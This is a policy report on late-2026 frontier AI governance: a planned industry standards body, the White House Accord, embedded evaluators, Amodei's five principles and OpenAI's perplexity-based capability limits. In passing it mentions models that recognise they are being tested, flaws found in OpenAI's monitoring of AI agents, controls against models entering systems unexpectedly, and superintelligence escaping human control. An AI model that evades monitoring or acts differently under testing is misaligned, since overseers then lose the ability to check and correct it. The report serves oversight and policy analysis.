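The industry already has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported that the founders pledged to share best practices with each other, lawmakers and researchers. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* introduced the association's first director and a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. Amazon and Meta joined later.

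To join, a company must show that it is building or deploying frontier models and has a record of building safety measures into its work, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* noted at the launch that members must also take part in joint projects. These conditions concern a company's general record, so a member could meet them and still release a model that the other members thought unsafe. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders described it as only "one vehicle" for discussion and action across companies.

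On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body, led by the United States, that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). He wrote that it would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for computing (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

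The computing could be expensive. On The Last Ones, reliably detecting a model that succeeds one time in twenty could take about 60 tries of 100 million tokens each, or up to 6 billion tokens in total.

For a time the government seemed likely to take part. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give officials early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that the review period was 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA.

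*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that another draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and that the plan for a body with federal oversight stalled with it.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun their discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

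The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reports, the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan to run it. He advised the White House on AI policy until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the investment firm a16z.

No major news organisation seems to have reported a launch by 4 December. Most of what is known about the design comes from unnamed sources, and OpenAI has confirmed little beyond the general idea.

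### What the body would do

The reports describe the same few functions for the body, and 金融界 describes them most fully. Each would address a weakness in the current arrangements.

| Reported function | Present weakness | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for outside safety tests before release | Companies use different tests, tools and scoring rules | Whether the body would run any tests itself |
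| Rules for reporting incidents | The EU code, California and New York set different deadlines and definitions | Whether the public would see the reports |
| Turning voluntary promises into concrete practices | Frameworks rely on words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriately" | How demanding the practices would be |
| Qualifications for auditors of models and laboratories | Anyone can claim to be an AI auditor | Who would withdraw a qualification, and on what grounds |

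The third function is the most useful in the short term because it does not require companies to agree on what counts as dangerous. A practice standard could, for instance, require weapons classifiers to cover every route to a model, including contractors' chats like those Anthropic's classifiers missed. But as Responsible Care showed, a list of practices may change little unless someone also sets results that members must achieve.

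In September, the working group was still discussing whether the body should test models directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does this now. If the new body did too, it would run the same tests under the same conditions on every company's models, but it would need enough computing power and tight security around unreleased models. If it only accredited auditors, it would be cheaper to run, but each company could choose a lenient auditor from the approved list.

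Membership is also unsettled, and the two obvious lists of frontier developers differ. The Forum includes Microsoft and Amazon but did not include xAI in April, while the six companies that signed an accord with the White House in September include xAI and Nvidia but not Microsoft or Amazon. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are on both lists. The founders could set a cutoff based on training compute or revenue, as California does, or admit any company whose models score highly enough on agreed tests. Using test scores would bring in a small company with an unusually capable model, but someone would have to test the model before anyone knew the rules applied to it.

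The companies also have not said what the penalty for a breach would be, as Stan points out. A private association can at most expel a member, perhaps after fining it. In the earlier example of two developers, a company gains one point by releasing without safeguards. If each point is worth $1 billion and the body catches half of all breaches, expulsion deters the company only if it would lose more than $2 billion in business. Expulsion from FINRA is that serious for a broker because the law forbids non-members to trade. An expelled AI developer would lose comparable business only if governments, insurers or large customers refused to deal with non-members.

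### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report that the three companies would go ahead alone, Trump signed what is usually called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the accord's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

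The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports four milestones and lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
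| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor the models' alignment and keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and has no regulatory power over AI companies. A company that falsely claimed to comply might still be sued for deception, since California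 has already challenged OpenAI's safety promises as deceptive.

The arrangement resembles how a listed company checks its accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But a financial auditor checks the accounts against rules that apply to everyone. The Accord's minimum standards are "internal", so each company seems free to write its own. If one company records everything its AI agents do and another records one action in a hundred, both can pass as long as each follows its own standard.

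The planned standards body could fill this gap, because common practices would give auditors a standard to check companies against, and a qualification would show which auditors were competent. However, the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, and the body that would qualify them may not exist until 2027.

The Accord still adds to the Seoul commitments. xAI and Meta, which stayed out of November's Paris declaration, have both accepted an outside auditor in principle, and the dates are close enough that the public will soon know which companies have hired one. By 4 December, the visible results were the timetable and an outside assessment programme at OpenAI, which the company presents as part of keeping its promise.

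### Why competition law gets in the way

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. An agreement to delay dangerous products is hard to distinguish from an agreement to hold back products for profit, because in both cases the companies are better off if they all wait. In the earlier example, the two developers gain from a joint delay only by avoiding accidents, but an official assessing a real agreement would have to trust the companies about how dangerous their models were or find someone who could check.

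The risk depends on what the companies do together. Sharing a warning about a new kind of attack is fairly safe because it restrains nobody. A common test or a qualification for auditors is also fairly safe, unless the companies use it to shut someone out. The riskiest arrangement would be a joint halt, such as the one proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga, 2023). Under that scheme, when one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work and the others learn of the discovery. They then pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

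In September Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports his warning that this could be seen as "moat digging", meaning leading companies would use safety rules to keep competitors out.

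According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would create an exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. As Mills describes it, the bill would protect the least risky kind of cooperation but not a joint delay. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that an American waiver would have no effect in Europe, where the companies have nobody to ask for one.

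Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it does not justify rejecting every exemption. Congress could limit a waiver to models above a stated level of capability, require the companies to publish their agreements, and let the waiver expire after a few years. Supervision by a public agency would help even more. When the SEC approves a FINRA rule, an official has judged whether the rule protects investors or merely established brokers. Having lost federal oversight, the three AI companies can no longer answer the antitrust objection by pointing to such a review, so a purely private body is in a worse legal position than the one Hassabis proposed.

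The need for strong penalties makes the problem worse. Expulsion can deter companies only if it is expensive. But if it costs a company billions because customers and governments shun non-members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will have gained great influence over who can sell frontier AI, which is what antitrust authorities fear.

### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the sharpest criticism from inside the industry on 13 September, when he accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. Cohere signed the Paris declaration two months later, so it does not seem to object to common standards that it helps write.

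Smaller developers have reason to worry about the fixed cost of testing and auditing, which would take a larger share of their revenue. If, hypothetically, it came to $20 million per model, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. A common proposal is to exempt small companies, as California's law does from its main duties, which works as long as they don't build dangerous models. It might be better for the large members to pay for testing everyone's models, which their profits would allow, though the smaller companies would then depend on tests that their competitors had paid for.

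Open-weight developers face a different difficulty, because no sufficiently capable open-weight model can meet a standard that requires safeguards an attacker cannot remove. These developers could reasonably distrust a body founded by three companies that sell access to closed models. But the requirement would reflect a real difference in risk, which Meta already takes into account when it considers an open release. The body could reduce this distrust by testing only for dangerous abilities, so that an open-weight model below the threshold would pass like any other. It could not bind developers that chose not to join, in China or elsewhere.

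Neither Meta nor Nvidia seems to have publicly rejected the standards body, though both are often counted among its opponents. Both companies signed the Accord, and their chief executives' remarks in September were more general. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination, Fladgate reports. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers use, called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times.

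Zuckerberg's argument is right about failures that drive away a company's own customers, but it is weaker for harms that fall mostly on outsiders, such as an attack on a hospital by someone using the model. If Huang is right about how severe those harms could be, the burden of strict standards for catastrophic risks would outweigh their benefits. But the body would also deal with incidents that have already happened, such as the breach of Hugging Face, and the need for that work does not depend on any forecast about humanity's future.

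*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds a variety of proposals without clear rules, and calls for others besides the companies to take part in governance. The planned standards body is a good example of such a proposal, because its founders have not settled its membership or penalties.

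### Companies judging themselves

According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Abdu and Jacobs argue in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that AI companies describe their benchmarks and evaluations in the language of standards to make their own expertise look legitimate. Calling a company's new test a standard can make it sound like an established engineering norm.

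Amodei seems to share some of these doubts. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the Accord but warned that the public would be at risk if even one company went back on its voluntary commitments. If he is right, a voluntary body isn't enough, even with good rules. Its defenders can argue that it could start work years before Congress passes a law, and that the law could then adopt its tests and auditors.

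The founders could also give outsiders a majority on the board, as at FINRA, but they have not published a plan to do so. Elon Musk suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. The nuclear power industry uses similar peer inspections, but an AI company would have reason to fail a rival's model or copy what it learned, and the rival would have reason to reveal as little as possible.

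### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The most practical response so far has been to let independent evaluators work inside a company with something like an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model just before release is not enough. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot test by questioning the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work, but the Hugging Face breach supports it, since that happened well before any final test.

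OpenAI tried the idea first, on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, each placed one researcher at the company. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but the company had someone accompany them and their OpenAI devices stayed in the building. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

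OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether a redaction was harmless or hid something embarrassing.

Anthropic offered better terms in its own arrangement, which it announced on 15 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic cannot block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, and METR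 can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

The right to describe redactions has already mattered, because METR could tell readers of its November study that Anthropic had removed important evidence.

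Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison counted against the arrangement, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Even with more staff, the arrangement would differ from bank supervision, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

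OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

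This restriction would matter most when an employee wanted to report something the company preferred to keep secret. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also has a legitimate concern that an evaluator who works inside several companies could carry proprietary information from one to another.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but concluded that the programme falls short of the pledge Altman made on his own. He thought it plausible that the programme satisfies the weaker commitments in the Accord, which OpenAI made alongside five other companies.

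OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. The planned body could write some, starting with where the two companies now differ: whom evaluators may talk to, what they may publish and whether they may disclose that something was redacted. METR works inside both companies, so it could describe what each company's terms allowed it to find, as far as its agreements permit.

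## The November 2026 proposals for common capability limits

Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, and neither company has to hold back a model because of what they find. On 30 November 2026, the heads of both companies proposed limits for every frontier developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law under which public authorities could stop a model. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, based partly on a measurement OpenAI published eight days earlier.

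### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He wanted embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China alongside export controls. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. The table follows Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

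| Principle | What the law would require | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before general release, when training of a new frontier model starts, and when internal use starts, with publication of serious incidents | None of its own |
| Testing and auditing | Tests and audits by a government agency or an outsider that the government has licensed | Authorities could stop release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable |
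| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's for independent evaluators, who check the safeguards and how the company runs them | None of its own |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next generation | The responsible agency could extend the wait |
| Pacing by safety thresholds | Safety and security standards that match a model's capability | Authorities could stop training or deployment if a model reaches a level without meeting its standard |

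Two of the principles let authorities block a model, on different grounds. Under the testing principle, someone examines a particular model and judges its risk. The pacing principle would tie the required protection to the model's capability, so authorities could stop a model that lacked that protection without first proving that the model would cause harm. This is an if-then commitment enforced by the state. Anthropic's February recommendations to the industry had similar content but no legal force.

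The law would also apply earlier in a model's development than most existing rules, because it would require a risk assessment at the start of training. That requirement might at least have made OpenAI consider the risks of the testing stage, when the Hugging Face breach occurred.

The blogger thezvi supports the first two principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. A reluctant company can write a risk report that technically complies with the law but reveals little, and the major developers already test their models. Someone would still have to decide what a report must contain and which test results count as failure. Amodei's outline gives that job to the state, which would need a detailed statute or a capable regulator to do it.

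Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every AI rule. His plan therefore avoids a weakness of California's SB 813, which would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

### The wait before a model helps to build its successor

The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and each generation speeds up work on the next. Anthropic already does this in part, since its models write most of its code. Amodei opposes the full version, in which no human takes part. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, he compares a wait between models to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model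 before it influences the next one.

To see when the wait would matter, suppose developers must wait after each new model before starting work on its successor, and that building the successor then takes either 120 days, as it might now, or 10 days with heavy automation.

| Wait | Generations a year if building takes 120 days | Generations a year if building takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 36.5 |
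| 14 days | 2.7 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.7 |

At the slower speed, a 90-day wait removes more than a third of the generations. At the faster speed, it removes nine-tenths of them and keeps the pace near its starting point. A 14-day wait at the faster speed would still allow five times as many generations as the slower process produces with no wait. The calculation exaggerates the effect of waiting, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

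In its own trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models. Staff can still use the model for security and safety research once they have confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei called this a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

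Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too small to be worth discussing. After the September essay, he had compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and he wants the car to stop. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the proposed legal waits would total 360 to 540 days, so his objection is much stronger against the trial than against the law.

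Companies could evade both versions. A wait limits how often a new generation can appear, but not how large each improvement is. If the legal wait applies only after a large gain in capability, a company could make several smaller gains, each below the limit. The exemption for safety work is sensible but hard to police, because a better training environment can make a model both safer and more capable. An inspector would need to see what staff do with the model each day, which is a good reason to combine the wait with embedded evaluators.

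### The training run that Anthropic postponed

Anthropic has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continue. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large body of data. The company wanted to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

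As part of the work behind the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and plans to move more than 100 others. It now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had caused the delay, whereas OpenAI's September pause followed one. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require any delay, so it goes beyond what the company had promised. However, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original start date, and the company can end the delay whenever it likes.

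### OpenAI's limits relative to people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post by Altman and Brockman, proposes two principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. Even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

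The second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

The first principle goes further than anything in Amodei's outline. A developer that had solved alignment and security would pass all of Amodei's tests but could still have to stop under OpenAI's principle. Altman conceded on X that this was "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

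The details include where to put the first limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI better. His example of a sufficient advance was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. But he set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

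### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques harness what it has learned.

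Before each token of a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next are p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>N</sub>, then:

perplexity = exp[ −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N ]

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, which average 1.386. The exponential of 1.386 is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

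OpenAI reports the average before the last step, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. On its main dataset, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company saw powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects further abilities of this kind between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be. A first limit just above 0.70 would fit his reasoning, though he has not proposed one.

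As a threshold, perplexity has two advantages over the tests in company frameworks. It does not depend on elicitation, since the model only has to predict text. It also tends to improve gradually during training, so a developer can see a limit approaching. A METR employee who supported OpenAI's step in a personal capacity called it much better than compute alone, because more efficient methods now account for a large part of AI progress.

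### Why the scores are hard to compare

Pachocki concedes that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) notes that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. A competitor therefore cannot run the same test, and outsiders cannot verify the results. A common dataset would help, but a company close to a limit could train on less similar material, making its model look weaker than it is.

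Companies also divide text into tokens differently, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out. Suppose two models give the same overall probability to a text, but one divides it into 10% more tokens. If the model with fewer tokens scores 0.99, the other scores 0.90, because the same uncertainty is spread over more tokens. That gap is slightly larger than the one OpenAI reports between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measuring uncertainty per character would solve this part of the problem.

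The more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI began to treat its models as High in biology during that period, a change that a limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have reflected.

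Some of any text is unpredictable, so even the best possible model would score above zero, and nobody knows how far above. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's data were 0.60, moving from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable uncertainty, and so would moving from 0.70 to 0.68. If it were 0.40, moving from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove only about a fifteenth. Regulators who chose evenly spaced limits could therefore allow increases in ability of very different sizes.

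*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that low perplexity doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. One model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.49, so it always favours the wrong one, but its perplexity is 2.04. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions and 0.0001 on the tenth, so it is right nine times out of ten but has a higher perplexity of 2.76.

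thezvi still considers the measure useful and wants every frontier developer to publish its scores, even before anyone can compare them across companies. A sharp fall within one company's own series would be a warning in itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR also called it a natural measure to track and to set limits around. These are good arguments for disclosure. A binding limit would need more, including a common test and a second measure for what happens after pretraining. Even then, a perplexity score does not show how far a model is ahead of people, so OpenAI's first principle has no obvious yardstick.

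### A law or an agreement

Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The two proposals share the idea that a developer should have to show better safeguards before its models become more capable, but they differ on who would enforce this requirement.

| | Amodei's proposal | Altman and Brockman's proposal |
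|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Federal law, with stricter state laws allowed in most areas | Standards shared by developers |
| **Measurement** | Tests by an agency or licensed outsiders, with no single measure chosen | Perplexity alongside other evaluations |
| **Condition for going on** | Safety and security standards that match the model's capability | Proof of sufficient safeguards, with monitorability first |
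| **Enforcement** | Authorities can stop training, internal use or release | Not specified |
| **Role of government** | Tests models, licenses testers, blocks models and extends waits | Not specified |

Amodei's proposal specifies who could stop a model but not the capability level at which they could do so, while OpenAI's includes a capability scale but no one to enforce it.

OpenAI's own argument supports outside enforcement. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and a voluntary agreement wouldn't solve that problem unless somebody checked compliance. A statute would also avoid most of the antitrust problems of a joint halt, because companies would be obeying the government instead of restraining one another. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete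 solution".

### Critics who want a ban

Representative Greg Casar responded on the evening of 30 November that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the bill would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

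Some safety researchers also think the proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell what a model might later do. They say companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

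Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects the technology to bring great benefits, and believes that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes it or how he would find out if he were wrong. thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause by every relevant developer, because the answer would show how much of his case depends on rivals.

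How close pacing comes to a ban depends on the standards legislators choose. If the law required monitoring that nobody had yet invented, training above that level would stop until someone invented it. Westover and Sheffield's objection applies to this version too, since someone must still judge whether the monitoring works, but uncertainty about that would count against the developer.

### Whether the rules favour the leaders

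Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, complained that rules designed for developers with large legal teams would let the leading companies write the law and shut out everyone else. He also noted that Amodei writes pages about how to align AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. His first complaint resembles the "cartel" charge that Cohere's chief executive made in September.

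Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so a small company that builds on other people's models would probably be exempt, but a new challenger near the frontier would be covered. The fixed cost of tests and audits favours the leaders, but the limits would help their competitors. A company with the most capable new model would have to wait before using it in research, while competitors with older models carried on, and a fixed ceiling would let them catch up. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because the power to stop a competitor's training run would be valuable to anyone who could influence the regulator. Amodei's call for clear procedures only partly addresses this.

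Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice. He says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make legislation on his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing that promise by writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly.

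### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind a developer in China, and President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Two waits of 90 days add up to about six months, so in the worst case they could erase a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller because research with older models would continue during the waits.

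Amodei's answer is to slow Chinese developers by other means. Infocom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, end remote access from China to data centres, and protect model weights and secret methods from theft. He also wants stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and the objection therefore weaker. But export controls slow Chinese developers only while the controls work, and they would not make a Chinese company accept a threshold. Amodei's September plan relied on international coordination for that.

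### What Congress has done

At the end of November, Congress was already negotiating whether to add three export-control bills, which Amodei and OpenAI both support, to defence legislation that must pass before the end of the year. According to The Business Times, the bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. None of them would set a capability threshold for American developers.

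No bill based on the five principles seems to have appeared by early December. The chances of one may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers after the midterm elections. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for AI legislation but that the White House could be unreceptive. Trump could veto a bill that let officials stop a training run, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
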